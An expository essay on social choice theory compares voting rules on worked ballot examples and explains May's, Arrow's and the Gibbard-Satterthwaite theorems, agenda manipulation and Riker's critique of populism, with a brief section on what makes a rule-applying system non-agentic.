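# Aggregating human preferences by fixed rules: what simple systems without goals of their own can and cannot do

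## Preferences, rules and systems that only apply rules

Social choice theory is the study of how groups turn their members' preferences, votes or judgments into collective decisions. Its central problems go back to the late eighteenth century, when the Frenchmen Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet disagreed about how to count ranked ballots. The economist Kenneth Arrow gave the field its modern mathematical form in 1951. Much of the field concerns simple procedures that combine many people's reports into one result and need no understanding of what the result is for. Examples include a tally of crosses on ballot papers, a formula that ranks grant applications by their reviewers' scores, and an algorithm that assigns pupils to schools from lists of preferences. How far such procedures can succeed depends on whether they work in practice and whether they settle a group's disagreements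 in a way that the members, including those who lose, have reason to accept.

### Profiles and rules

In this field, a preference is a comparison between options, such as preferring A to B. Theorists usually assume that each person can rank all the options consistently, so that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Each person submits a report to the system. Depending on the system, the report may be a single name, a full ranking, a set of acceptable options or a number for each option. It may differ from what the person really prefers.

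A *profile* is a collection of reports, one from each person. An *aggregation rule* is a function that assigns a collective outcome to every possible profile. The outcome may be one winner, a tie, or a ranking of all the options.

"Function" has its mathematical sense here. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains, an aggregation rule is a mapping from inputs to outputs, not a set of instructions. The entry presents majority rule for three voters and two options as a table of eight rows, one for each combination of votes, with the group's decision in the last column. Anyone with the table can look up the decision without knowing what a majority is. Any way of filling in the last column is formally an aggregation rule. Each decision can be the first option, the second option or a tie, so there are 3⁸ = 6,561 such rules, and majority rule is one of them.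 Another is the rule that copies Voter 1's vote into every row, which theorists call a dictatorship.

Such tables grow fast. If nine people each rank three options without ties, each has six possible rankings, so the table needs a row for each of 6⁹, or about ten million, profiles. If the rule ignores who cast which ballot, 2,002 rows are enough. For a national election, a few lines of counting instructions would be more practical and give the same results. But because a table could in principle replace those instructions, applying the rule requires no foresight or judgment. The table for nine voters and three options has no row for a tenth voter or a fourth option. Strictly speaking, majority rule among two people is a different mathematical object from majority rule among three, and someone has to decide how to extend one to the other.

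### Systems without goals

Here, a *non-agentic system* is a system that applies a fixed aggregation rule and has no goals, no plans and no power to change the rule. This definition is stipulated because there is no settled boundary between agents and other systems. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that an observer can describe any system with outputs as if it pursued a goal, and that whether the description is meaningful depends on standards the observer supplies. For example, one could say that a vote-counting program aims to elect the candidate with the most votes, and nothing about how the program works would rule this out.

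Recent work on artificial agents makes the stipulation less arbitrary. *Discovering Agents* (2022) proposes that a system is an agent if it would change its policy when its actions came to affect the world differently. If electing A began to bring ruin instead of prosperity, the counting program would still return A on the same ballots. The voters might well fill in different ballots, but then the agents are the voters, not the program. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds on the same idea and gives heating and cooling at fixed temperature thresholds as its example of behaviour with no adaptation.

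Agentic systems also differ from vote counts in the settings where they operate. According to *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026), agentic systems accumulate experience over long periods, act autonomously in open environments, and often have to trade off vague or conflicting goals where a fixed procedure would not be enough. A vote count accepts only a fixed list of inputs, so a lookup table could in principle carry it out. The table would fail in an open environment. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) points out that memorised responses are practical only in fairly simple environments and allow nothing better than naive interpolation when the input is unfamiliar.

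A system's complexity does not determine whether it is non-agentic. A school-assignment algorithm may run for hours over a million preference lists and still be non-agentic, while a simple village vote is not if the clerk may overrule the count.

A non-agentic system cannot revise its own rule, so someone or something else must do so. A *first-order rule* applies directly to people's reports, such as "count the first choices and pick the option with the most". A *second-order rule* is a rule for choosing, checking or revising a first-order rule. A club has one if its statutes require a two-thirds vote to change its method of election, and this rule is as mechanical as counting the votes. A country whose courts may strike down an electoral law also has a second-order rule, but one that leaves room for judgment.

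### Five voting rules and one set of ballots

Suppose that nine people have to choose one of three options, A, B and C, and rank them as follows.

| People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | C | B | A |
| 2 | B | C | A |

*Plurality* counts only first choices, and the option that gets the most of them wins. A has four, C has three and B has two, so A wins, even though five of the nine people rank A last.

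*Instant runoff*, also known as ranked-choice voting, also uses the lower rankings on each ballot. If no option has more than half of the first choices, the count drops the option with the fewest and transfers each of its ballots to the next choice on that ballot, repeating until one option has a majority. Here B is dropped first, its two ballots go to C, and C beats A by five to four.

*Pairwise majority* uses the same rankings to compare the options two at a time. B beats A by five votes to four and C by six to three. An option that beats every other is a *Condorcet winner*, so B is one, even though instant runoff eliminated it in the first round. A, the plurality winner, loses to both B and C by five to four, which makes it the "Condorcet loser". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* treats the possibility of electing such an option as the most pervasive problem with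 plurality.

The *Borda count* gives each option points for its position in each voter's ranking. With three options, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a last place none. B gets 11 points and A and C get 8 each, so B wins again. Adding up the votes each option receives in its pairwise contests gives the same totals (for B, five plus six), so the two procedures compute the same mapping.

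Borda and Condorcet sometimes disagree, because Condorcet's test counts only the head-to-head contests an option wins, while Borda's score also reflects the margins. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (Flanigan and Volić, 2026) gives an example with eleven ballots and four candidates in which one candidate beats every rival head to head, a second wins the Borda count by 20 points to 19, and a third wins under instant runoff. Instant runoff and Condorcet methods seem to disagree rarely in real elections. The same survey cites research on about 3,000 of them in which the methods agreed over 99% of the time.

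Under *approval voting* each person marks every option he or she finds acceptable, and the option with the most marks wins. The table above does not determine the winner, because a ranking does not show where a person draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable. If all nine people approve only their first choice, A wins. If all nine approve their first two, B wins because it is on every ballot. If the two people in the last row approve both B and C while the other seven approve only their favourite, C wins with five approvals to A's four. All three results are compatible with honest voting, since nobody approves an option while leaving out one he or she likes better. Brams and Fishburn (2002) accordingly class approval voting with plurality as a nonranked procedure, separate from the Borda count.

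The nine people's preferences stayed the same throughout, yet any of the three options could win, depending on the rule. The textbook chapter *Aggregation* concludes from such examples that choosing an aggregation method is itself a value judgment. Voting on the method does not avoid that judgment. Suppose that the nine know one another's rankings and each votes for a rule that elects his or her favourite option. Four will vote for plurality, three for instant runoff, and two for pairwise majority or Borda. The group is divided over the rules in the same numbers as over the options, and if it chooses the rule by plurality, plurality wins.

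Condorcet himself found that pairwise majority can fail to produce a winner, though it may seem the most natural of the five rules because it extends to many options what everyone does with two. Suppose one person ranks three options A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority's preferences form a *majority cycle*, even though each person's ranking is free of cycles. There is no Condorcet winner, and whichever option the group picks, two of its three members would have preferred the same alternative. Theorists use the term *collective rationality* for the requirement that a group's ranking be complete and free of cycles, as one rational person's would be. Plurality and Borda satisfy it on these ballots, but only by declaring a three-way tie, which leaves the choice to a tie-break.

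### What a ranking leaves out

A ranking gives *ordinal information*, which shows which option a person prefers but not how strongly. The four people who rank A, B, C may find B almost as good as A or barely better than C, and their ballots look the same either way. *Cardinal information* also shows strength of preference, using a numerical utility scale on which the gaps between numbers are meaningful. Someone might put A at 10, B at 9 and C at 0. Borda points are not such a scale, because an option ranked second earns one point however close it came to being ranked first. Approval ballots add some crude information that a ranking lacks, because they sort the options into two grades.

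Even a full set of utilities is not enough to justify adding them up across people. Doubling all of one person's numbers leaves her preferences and their relative strengths unchanged but makes her count twice as much in the total. Putting different people's utilities on a common scale requires an *interpersonal comparison*, a judgment that one person gains or loses more than another from a change. Arrow held that such comparisons have no meaning, and his framework leaves them out.

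### Two tests for a rule

A rule has *technical feasibility* if it always gives an answer, can be computed, needs only information that people can supply, and withstands misreporting tolerably well. Pairwise majority on its own gives no answer when there is a cycle, so usable versions add a fallback. The economist Duncan Black's procedure elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise uses the Borda count. Computation is no obstacle for the five rules above, but it can be for others. Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, proposed electing the option that needs the fewest swaps in the voters' rankings to become the Condorcet winner. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the winner under his method is computationally hard to find. A complete ranking of twenty candidates already requires a lot of information from a voter, and utilities require more.

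Misreporting is the hardest part of this test. A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. Plurality is not strategyproof, as the small example shows. If the two people who rank B first vote honestly, A wins, which is their worst outcome, but if both name C instead, C wins by five votes to four. "Tolerably well" is a deliberately weak standard, because a rule can meet it even if people could gain by misreporting, as long as this does little damage in practice.

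A rule is *legitimate* if the people bound by the outcome, including the losers, have good reason to accept it because of how the group reached it. Grudging compliance is not enough, but the outcome need not be the best one. A rule can be feasible without being legitimate, as dictatorship shows. It always gives an answer, takes no computation, needs only one person's report and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is trivially strategyproof. It is more feasible than any other rule in this section, but it gives no one except the dictator a reason to accept the outcome.

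The question of legitimacy is harder to answer with ordinary voting rules. Under plurality, the five people who rank A last still get A. One could truthfully tell them that every vote counted the same. They could reply that either of the other options would have beaten A in a head-to-head vote, and that nobody asked them to make those comparisons.

### Five positions

Five positions on what fixed rules can do recur in social choice theory, welfare economics, the theory of group agency and democratic theory.

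- A fair voting rule is enough, because people whom a rule treats as equals have reason to accept its results even when they lose.
- No ranking rule can be satisfactory, since Arrow's theorem proves that none for three or more options meets a short list of modest-looking conditions, and so talk of "the will of the people" promises something that no count can deliver.
- The trouble lies in the poverty of rankings, and a system that collected comparable utilities and added them up would escape it.
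- A group that has to stay consistent across many connected decisions cannot leave them to a fixed rule, and must become something like a reasoning agent itself.
- Preferences have a claim on others only after their holders have defended them with reasons, so that even a flawless count of untested preferences settles little.

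## The view that a fair voting rule is enough

On the first and least demanding view, a voting rule must treat the members of a group as equals, but its results need not be consistent in the way one person's choices would be. One objection to this view is that majority preferences can be cyclical. According to the Public Choice Society (2024), Arrow and Black had both demonstrated this, and economists and political scientists took Arrow and, less emphatically, Black to have shown that democracy in the sense of majority voting could not work. The American economist James Buchanan replied in 1954 that a cycle is a defect only in something that ought to have consistent preferences, and that a society is not such a thing.

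### Society is not a person

In *Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets*, Buchanan (1954) objected to judging groups by a standard made for individuals. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea would always rather have a different drink from the one she has. But when a group of three has majorities that cycle in the same way, each member still has a consistent ranking, and the cycle comes only from combining them. Buchanan wrote that voting rests on a "philosophy of individualism which presumes no social utility" (quoted by DBx in *Quotation of the Day…* on the blog Café Hayek).

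Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave a fuller statement in chapter 4 of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), which is online at Econlib as *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*. They describe a group decision as the result of applying an agreed rule to the members' separate choices. They see no reason to expect order among such results, or to think order desirable if a change of rules could produce it. Calling a group's decisions rational because they serve goals assumed for the group works only where the members already share those goals, and people vote largely because they do not.

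Buchanan also thought that cycles do some good. Boettke and Leeson report in *Hayek, Arrow, and the Problems of Democratic Decision-Making* that he saw them as a sign of shifting coalitions, and that he considered majority rule acceptable in a free society because a new majority can always reverse what the last one did. In a three-person cycle, each person is in the majority on two of the three comparisons. If the same five people out of nine won every vote, the other four would have little reason to keep accepting the results. Buchanan and Tullock add that collective choice is a continuing process, so someone who cares little about today's question can trade her vote for support on a later one.

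The prospect of shifting majorities gives losers a good reason to accept a result if they can expect to win sometimes. It gives no such reason to a permanent minority that is outvoted on every question along the same religious or ethnic line.

### Two options: May's theorem

Buchanan's argument removes an objection to voting but doesn't show which rule is fair. For two options, the mathematician Kenneth May gave an exact answer in 1952, when he proved that majority rule is the only aggregation rule that satisfies four conditions. For most of these conditions, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the rules that become possible when a group gives the condition up.

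- *Universal domain*: the rule returns a result for every possible combination of votes. Without this condition a group could use a rule that has a result only for unanimous votes and is undefined for the rest.
- *Anonymity*: the result depends on the votes and not on who cast them. Dropping it lets in dictatorship, and also weighted majority rules such as one vote per share in a company.
- *Neutrality*: if every voter changes sides, the result changes sides too. Dropping it lets in rules that favour one option, for instance by requiring two thirds for a change and otherwise keeping things as they are. A jury that presumes innocence breaks neutrality on purpose.
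- *Positive responsiveness*: votes that move towards an option never hurt it, and they break a tie in its favour. Dropping it lets in a rule under which either option needs two thirds to win and anything less is a tie. With nine voters, an option that has four votes is then tied, and it is still tied after a fifth voter comes over.

The proof can be illustrated with nine voters choosing between A and B. By anonymity, only the number of votes matters. If five votes for A and four for B gave a tie or a win for B, then by neutrality four votes for A and five for B would give a tie or a win for A. If one B voter then switched to A, the count would be five to four, and A would have to win by positive responsiveness, which contradicts the assumption. Each further switch to A keeps A the winner for the same reason, so A also wins with larger majorities. Of the 6,561 possible rules for three voters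 and two options, only majority rule meets May's conditions.

A rule needs no intelligence to meet the four conditions, and because of them one can tell a loser that her vote counted as much as anyone's and that neither option had a head start. The Rae-Taylor theorem adds a reason for majority rule that someone could accept before knowing what the vote will be about. Suppose that three people are each as likely to want a change as to oppose it, independently of one another. Under majority rule, each gets the result she wants three times in four. If a change needs all three votes, this falls to five times in eight. However, the theorem assumes that getting one's way is worth the same to everybody, which advocates of adding up utilities deny.

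### Majorities and the truth

Some votes concern a question that has a correct answer, such as whether a defendant is guilty or a bridge is safe. Condorcet's jury theorem provides a different defence of majority rule for these votes. It assumes that each voter has the same chance of being right, and that this chance is better than one half (competence). It also assumes that, given the facts, one voter being right makes no other voter more or less likely to be right (independence). If both assumptions hold, the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

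If eleven voters choose between two answers and each is independently right with probability 0.6, the majority is right with probability 0.753. The majority is right when at least six voters are, so this probability is the sum of C(11, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹¹⁻ᵏ for k from 6 to 11, where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of eleven. With 101 such voters, it rises to about 0.98. The majority is more reliable than any single voter, even though nobody has compared the voters' reasons. If the two answers are equally likely to begin with, no other aggregation rule is more reliable.

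If voters are more often wrong than right, a majority of them is even less reliable than a single voter. If each of the eleven is right with probability 0.5, so is the majority, and adding voters does not help. At 0.4, the majority is right with probability 0.247, and with 101 voters that falls to about 0.02. Voters' competence is an empirical matter and differs from question to question. Buchanan and Tullock themselves give a reason to worry about it. A voter who knows that a decision will be made whatever she does can abstain, or choose without considering the alternatives carefully, which a shopper spending her own money usually would not do.

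Failures of independence are harder to notice. If all eleven voters copy one opinion leader who is right with probability 0.6, the majority is also right with probability 0.6. If they follow three independent leaders, each right with probability 0.6, in blocs of four, four and three, any two blocs make a majority and the figure rises only to 0.648. Voters who never speak to each other can still rely on the same evidence. Work reviewed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that under realistic assumptions the majority's reliability stops at some ceiling below certainty, such as the probability that the shared evidence is not misleading. If a hundred thousand voters all rely on the same forged document, their number does not protect them from being misled. The philosopher Franz Dietrich has argued that a group can never have evidence for both of Condorcet's assumptions at once.

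The theorem also depends on the unstated assumption that people vote honestly. Suppose that eleven jurors all want the correct verdict but can convict only if they are unanimous. A juror who privately leans towards innocence affects the verdict only when the other ten vote to convict. If those ten are voting honestly, she has good reason to think she is mistaken, and so to vote against her own judgment. But if every juror reasons like this, the votes no longer reflect the jurors' eleven individual judgments.

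The jury theorem thus supports a fixed rule for some questions and under some conditions. It does not apply to a vote about what to build on a vacant plot, where there may be no correct answer.

### Options on a line

May's theorem and the jury theorem, as stated here, concern votes between two options, and cycles can arise only with three or more. In 1948 Black found a broad class of cases in which pairwise majority voting works just as well with many options. Suppose that five councillors must set a local tax at 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 per cent. Their favourite rates are 1, 2, 3, 5 and 5, and each councillor likes a rate less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Such preferences are called *single-peaked*, because a graph of how much each person likes each rate has one peak.

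The middle favourite, 3 per cent, beats every other rate. The three councillors whose favourites are 3 or more vote for it over any lower rate, and the three whose favourites are 3 or less vote for it over any higher rate. Black proved that with single-peaked preferences and an odd number of voters, there are no majority cycles and the median voter's favourite is the Condorcet winner.

This job is very easy for a non-agentic system, which only has to collect one number from each person and find the middle one. Nobody gains by lying about their number. The councillor who wants 2 per cent, for example, can shift the median only by naming a rate above 3 per cent, which moves the result further from what she wants.

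The condition holds if, for any three options on the line, nobody ranks the middle one last. In Condorcet's three-person cycle, each option is somebody's last choice, so no arrangement on a line meets the condition. One person can be enough to cause this. Suppose three people are choosing between low, medium and high spending on a local school. The first ranks them low, medium, high, and the second medium, high, low. The third is a parent who will pay for a private school unless the local one is excellent, so she ranks them high, low, medium. Her preferences are reasonable, but they make the majority preferences cycle.

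Cohesion can take other forms. Amartya Sen showed in 1966 that a weaker condition is enough: in every set of three options, there is one that nobody ranks first, one that nobody ranks second, or one that nobody ranks last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites opinion polls taken before and after group discussion. Their results are consistent with the idea that discussion helps people see a question along one shared dimension, though the encyclopedia adds that more evidence is needed. In all these cases, the order in the outcome comes from the voters and not from the rule, so the rule works well for a group whose members agree on what the question is, even if they disagree on the answer.

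### The order of the votes

Arrow first defended collective rationality by saying that social choices should reflect rational choice-making, which is the idea Buchanan attacked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) describes how he changed his argument in the second edition of his book, in 1963. He now argued that a group needs a transitive ranking, one in which A ranks above C whenever A ranks above B and B above C, so that its choice does not depend on the path taken to reach it. This reply appeals to what individuals can complain about and does not treat society as a person.

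In an example from Boettke and Leeson, a three-member city council has to decide what to do with a vacant lot.

| Councillor | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Park | Garage | School |
| 2 | Garage | School | Park |
| 3 | School | Park | Garage |

The council votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third. If it starts with park against garage, the park wins and then loses to the school. If it starts with garage against school, the garage wins and then loses to the park. If it starts with park against school, the school wins and then loses to the garage. The option left out of the first vote always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the outcome, even though each vote is a fair majority vote that meets all of May's conditions.

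The order of the votes still settles the outcome when councillors vote strategically. Under the first order, Councillor 1 can see that an honest vote for the park leads to the school, which she likes least. If she votes for the garage in the first round, it wins there and then beats the school. When all three councillors look ahead in this way, the three orders produce the garage, the school and the park respectively, so each order has a different winner than it had under honest voting.

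A longer agenda can produce a worse result. Suppose there is a fourth option, the same park at twice the cost, which every councillor ranks directly below the cheaper park. The council first votes between the cheaper park and the school, and the school wins. The school then loses to the garage. Finally, the garage loses to the expensive park by two votes to one, since Councillors 1 and 3 prefer either park to the garage. After three majority votes, the council has chosen the expensive park, although all three members prefer the cheaper one, which was available from the start.

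Buchanan could answer that the council would notice and vote unanimously to swap the expensive park for the cheap one. It could do so only if it were able to reopen the question. His defence of cycles depends on a later majority being able to undo what an earlier one did, which is true of a tax rate but much less true of a building. When a decision is hard to reverse, it matters how the council reached it, and a councillor who got the wrong building because of the order of the agenda has a grievance that Buchanan cannot answer by pointing to shifting majorities.

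The grievance does not arise when there is a Condorcet winner and people vote honestly, because that option wins every vote it enters and so prevails in any order. Arrow's reply therefore applies to cases without a Condorcet winner, and how common these are is an empirical question.

### Asking for less than a full ranking

Charles Plott worked out the idea of path independence ten years after Arrow mentioned it. A group divides the options into smaller sets, chooses from each set, and then chooses among the results. The procedure is path independent if the final choice is the same however the options are divided. Plott showed that this requires less than Arrow had demanded, because it is enough for strict preference to be transitive, even if indifference is not. Theorists call this weaker condition *quasi-transitivity*. It allows a group to be indifferent between A and B and between B and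 C, and still prefer A to C.

In 1969 Sen found a rule with quasi-transitive results that meets all of Arrow's other conditions. Under one rule of this kind, the group prefers one option to another only if every member does, and treats all other pairs as ties. The rule avoids cycles because it leaves almost every pair tied. On the nine ballots used to compare plurality with the Borda count, for example, the voters don't all agree on the order of any two options, so A, B and C all tie.

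The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that a voting rule for three or more options is an oligarchy if it accepts all possible rankings, respects unanimous preferences, compares each pair of options only by how people rank that pair, and always yields a quasi-transitive result. In an oligarchy, some set of people get their way whenever they all agree, and each of them can block any group preference that goes against her own. The set may contain one person, who is then a dictator, or a few people, or everybody, as under the unanimity rule. Gibbard (2014), in *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions*, calls this a "liberum veto oligarchy", after the right of any deputy in the old Polish parliament to stop its business, and judges it vastly unsatisfactory.

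A still weaker requirement is that the group's strict preferences never form a cycle, a property known as *acyclicity*. This still guarantees a best option, or several tied ones, in any finite list. But it also leads to vetoes, at least for rules that compare options pair by pair, treat all options alike and never count added support against an option. If nobody has a veto under such a rule, any group of all the members but one can impose its preference between any two options. Suppose there are as many options as people, arranged in a circle, and each person ranks them by starting at a different option and going round in the same direction. For each option, all but one person prefer it to the next, so the group does too, and its preferences form a cycle. With three people, these are the council's ballots. To avoid this cycle, the rule has to give somebody a veto.

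When there are fewer options than people, a voting rule can exclude cycles without requiring unanimity. No individual's ranking goes in a circle, so each person must disagree with at least one step of any cycle. If a strict preference needs seven votes out of nine, at most two people can disagree with each step, so a cycle needs at least five steps and cannot occur with four options or fewer. A two-thirds requirement, six votes out of nine, allows even a cycle of three. In a large electorate with five candidates, only a threshold above 80 per cent would exclude cycles altogether, and few candidates in a contested election would beat each other by that much. No single person has a veto under such a threshold, but any fifth of the voters can block a preference.

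### Picking an outcome

A council deciding how to fill a vacant lot needs one decision, not a ranking of everything that could go there. Gibbard traces Arrow's difficulty chiefly to two requirements. *Independence*, in his sense, means that a choice does not depend on how people rank unavailable options. *Fixity* means that the choice follows from a single social preference that stays the same whatever options are available. Buchanan's argument counts against Fixity. If there is no collective mind, there is no standing collective preference for the choice to follow from, and a system that only picks outcomes does not need one.

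Such a system can collect full rankings from everyone at once and apply a rule that doesn't depend on the order of votes, such as the Borda count or Black's combination of Condorcet and Borda. Nobody can then steer the result by choosing that order, and neither of these rules would ever choose the expensive park over the cheap one. On the council's original three ballots, however, a rule that treats people alike and options alike can only return a tie. Renaming the park "garage", the garage "school" and the school "park" produces the same three ballots, cast by different councillors, so nothing in them favours any option. The council would have to draw lots. This treats the councillors as equals, so people who think a fair procedure is enough can accept it as a way to end a cycle.

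Under the Borda count, adding an option can change how the existing options compare. With the cheap park, the garage and the school on the ballot, each gets three points. If the expensive park is added, the cheap park gets six points, the school five, the garage four and the expensive park three. The cheap park now wins, though no councillor has changed her mind about the first three options. A councillor who wants the cheap park can therefore get it by nominating a worse park and no longer needs to control the order of the votes.

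## The view that no ranking rule can be satisfactory

Under the Borda count, as under other rules, an option with no chance of winning can determine which of two serious options wins. Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more options, every rule that turns people's rankings into a group ranking has either this flaw or another that seems at least as bad. Pessimists about voting conclude from his theorem, and from later ones like it, that people cannot use a fixed rule to find out what a group wants, because often there is nothing that the group as a whole wants.

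### Arrow's conditions

The theorem is about rules that take each person's ranking and return a group preference for every pair of options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists five conditions for such a rule. The nine ballots used earlier to compare voting rules can illustrate these conditions. Four people rank the options A, B, C; three rank them C, B, A; and two rank them B, C, A.

- *Universal domain*: as in May's theorem, the rule accepts every possible combination of ballots, which here are complete and transitive rankings. It must deal with these nine ballots, and also with nine on which three people rank A, B, C, three B, C, A and three C, A, B.
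- *Ordering*: the group's preference is always complete and transitive. Pairwise majority gives the order B, C, A on the original ballots, but on the three-three-three ballots it goes round in a circle, so it fails this condition. It meets the other four.
- *Weak Pareto principle*: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group. The nine people do not all agree about any pair, so the condition has no effect on their ballots. If all nine ranked A, B, C, the group would have to put B above C. Plurality would leave B and C level, because neither has any first choices.
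- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the group's preference between two options depends only on how each person ranks those two. Under plurality, A is ahead of C by four to three. If the two people who rank B, C, A changed to C, B, A, then C would lead by five to four, although nobody had changed their mind about A and C.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is nobody whose strict preferences always become the group's. A rule that copied the first person's ballot would meet the other four conditions.

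Arrow proved that no rule for three or more options meets all five.

### The proof

One short proof starts with the whole group and finds smaller and smaller groups that can impose their preferences, until only one person is left. Suppose a rule meets the first four conditions, and leave tied rankings aside. A set of people is *decisive* if the rule puts one option above another whenever all of them do, whatever everyone else thinks. The nine people together are decisive by the weak Pareto principle.

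The first step is to show that a set of people with power over one pair of options has power over every pair. Suppose the rule ranks A above B whenever everyone in the set prefers A to B and everyone else prefers B to A. On any ballots where the members prefer A to C, independence means we can move B without changing how the rule ranks A against C. We place B between A and C on the members' ballots and above both on all the others. The rule then ranks A above B, by assumption, and B above C, because everyone agrees on it. By the ordering condition, it must rank A above C. This holds however everyone else ranks A against C, so the members always get their way on that pair. Similar arguments cover the remaining pairs, so the set is decisive.

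The second step makes the decisive set smaller. Divide a decisive set of two or more people into two parts, and suppose that everyone votes as follows.

| People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 1 of the decisive set | A | B | C |
| Part 2 of the decisive set | B | C | A |
| Everyone else | C | A | B |

Both parts prefer B to C, so the rule puts B above C. If it also puts A above C, it follows Part 1's preference against everyone else's. By independence, it does so whenever people divide this way over A and C, so by the first step Part 1 is decisive on its own. If the rule does not put A above C, then C is at least level with A, and B, which is above C, must be above A. Only Part 2 prefers B to A, so Part 2 is decisive on its own. Either way, a smaller set is decisive, and repeating the step eventually leaves one person, who is a dictator.

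The ballots in the table form Condorcet's cycle. Under majority rule, any five of the nine people are decisive. If those five split into groups of three and two, majorities prefer B to C by five to four, C to A by six to three, and A to B by seven to two. Majority rule avoids making either group decisive only because it can produce a cycle, which the ordering condition forbids.

### Which condition to give up

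Buchanan would give up the ordering condition, and groups with single-peaked preferences don't need universal domain. Without the weak Pareto principle, a rule could return the same ranking whatever the ballots, or the reverse of one person's ranking.

The Pareto principle can conflict with individual rights, as Sen showed in 1970. In his example, Lewd and Prude disagree about who should read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Lewd's first choice is for Prude to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than have Lewd read it. If each man decides what he himself reads, society must prefer Lewd reading it to nobody reading it, and nobody reading it to Prude reading it. But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so the Pareto principle requires society to prefer that too,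 which creates a cycle. Sen had in mind a planner comparing whole states of society, not an election, and some critics think he misdescribed what a right is.

Nearly all familiar voting rules for three or more options violate independence. On the nine ballots, the Borda count gives B 11 points and A 8. Suppose the four people who rank A, B, C switch to A, C, B. C now has 12 points, A has 8 and B has 7. B has gone from three points ahead of A to one point behind, although nobody has changed their mind about A versus B and five of the nine still prefer B.

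A defender of the Borda count can say that C's position is relevant, because a voter who ranks another option between A and B probably sees a larger gap between them. That is sometimes true, but the ranking also depends on which options were nominated. A voter who sees a very large gap between A and B cannot show it if no option on the ballot falls between them.

### Gaining by misreporting

A rule that breaks independence can also give voters a reason to lie about their preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example with fifteen people and four options.

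| People | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Y | X | Z | W |
| 6 | X | Z | W | Y |
| 8 | Z | X | Y | W |

With three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third, Z wins with 37 points, ahead of X with 36, Y with 11 and W with 6. The person in the first row prefers X to Z. If she instead reports the order X, Y, W, Z, then X gains a point and Z loses one, so X wins by 37 to 36. Both ballots rank X above Z, which is her true preference, and they differ only in where they place Y and W, which had no chance of winning.

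The eight people who want Z can do the same. If two of them falsely put Y above X, X drops to 35 points and Z wins again. The result then depends on who best guesses what the others will do, and the ballots no longer reflect what people think of Y.

Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that this problem is general. Their theorem covers rules that accept every combination of rankings, always pick exactly one winner and allow at least three options to win. Any such rule is either a dictatorship or not strategyproof. The theorem does not apply to majority rule between two options, because only two can win, or to the median rule for single-peaked preferences, because that rule does not have to accept every combination of rankings.

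The theorem shows only that, for some sets of ballots, someone could gain by lying. To do so, that person must know roughly how the others will vote and work out which false ballot would help. John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick showed in 1989 that for some rules this calculation can be computationally hard. Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees doubt that all strategic voting is objectionable. In the American presidential election of 2000, some supporters of Ralph Nader voted for Al Gore to keep out George W. Bush. Dowding and van Hees call this sincere manipulation, because these voters really did prefer Gore to Bush. The term does not cover the person who put W above Z, because that ranking was false.

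### Riker's conclusion

In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), the American political scientist William Riker used these theorems to argue against populism, by which he meant the view that laws and policies should express the will of the people as revealed by voting. Kurrild-Klitgaard, in *Empirical social choice*, identifies three phenomena at the core of the research Riker inspired: majorities may cycle, different voting methods may give different results, and politicians may manipulate decisions. Riker thought each of these made it harder to interpret an outcome as what the people want.

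In their conference talk *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, Brandt and Brandl (2019) used a set of ballots from fourteen voters on five options that illustrates how much the method can matter.

| People | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A | C | B | D | E |
| 4 | E | B | C | D | A |
| 3 | D | C | B | E | A |
| 2 | B | D | E | C | A |

A wins under plurality with five first choices. B wins the Borda count with 36 points to C's 34. C beats every other option head to head, so it wins under the Schulze method, a Condorcet method used by Wikipedia and the Debian software project. D wins under instant runoff, because B's two ballots and then E's four transfer to it. In a French-style runoff between the two options with the most first choices, E beats A by nine to five. Each option is therefore the choice of these fourteen people under some rule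 that a country or organisation uses.

Riker's other main argument is that the possibility of manipulation makes voting outcomes meaningless. Voters and politicians may misreport their preferences, trade votes or bring up a new issue to split a majority, and an observer who sees only the result cannot tell whether they did. Riker wrote that manipulated outcomes "are meaningless because they are manipulated", and that unmanipulated ones are meaningless too because nobody can distinguish them from manipulated ones (quoted in *Riker and the Mathematician's Fallacy*). He concluded that populism fails because it is empty, not because it is morally wrong. He defended liberal democracy, in which elections need only allow people to remove their rulers.

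### Replies to Riker

The philosopher Jules Coleman and the political scientist John Ferejohn argued in *Democracy and Social Choice* (1986) that Riker's case against populism also threatens his own liberal alternative. If election results are meaningless, voters may remove a good official as easily as a bad one. Riker accepted that the popular veto might sometimes be random and thought it still worth having. But removing officials at random gives them no more reason to behave well than never removing them. Coleman and Ferejohn also suggested reading populism as a claim about evidence, in which a vote is a fallible sign of the people's will but can still be useful.

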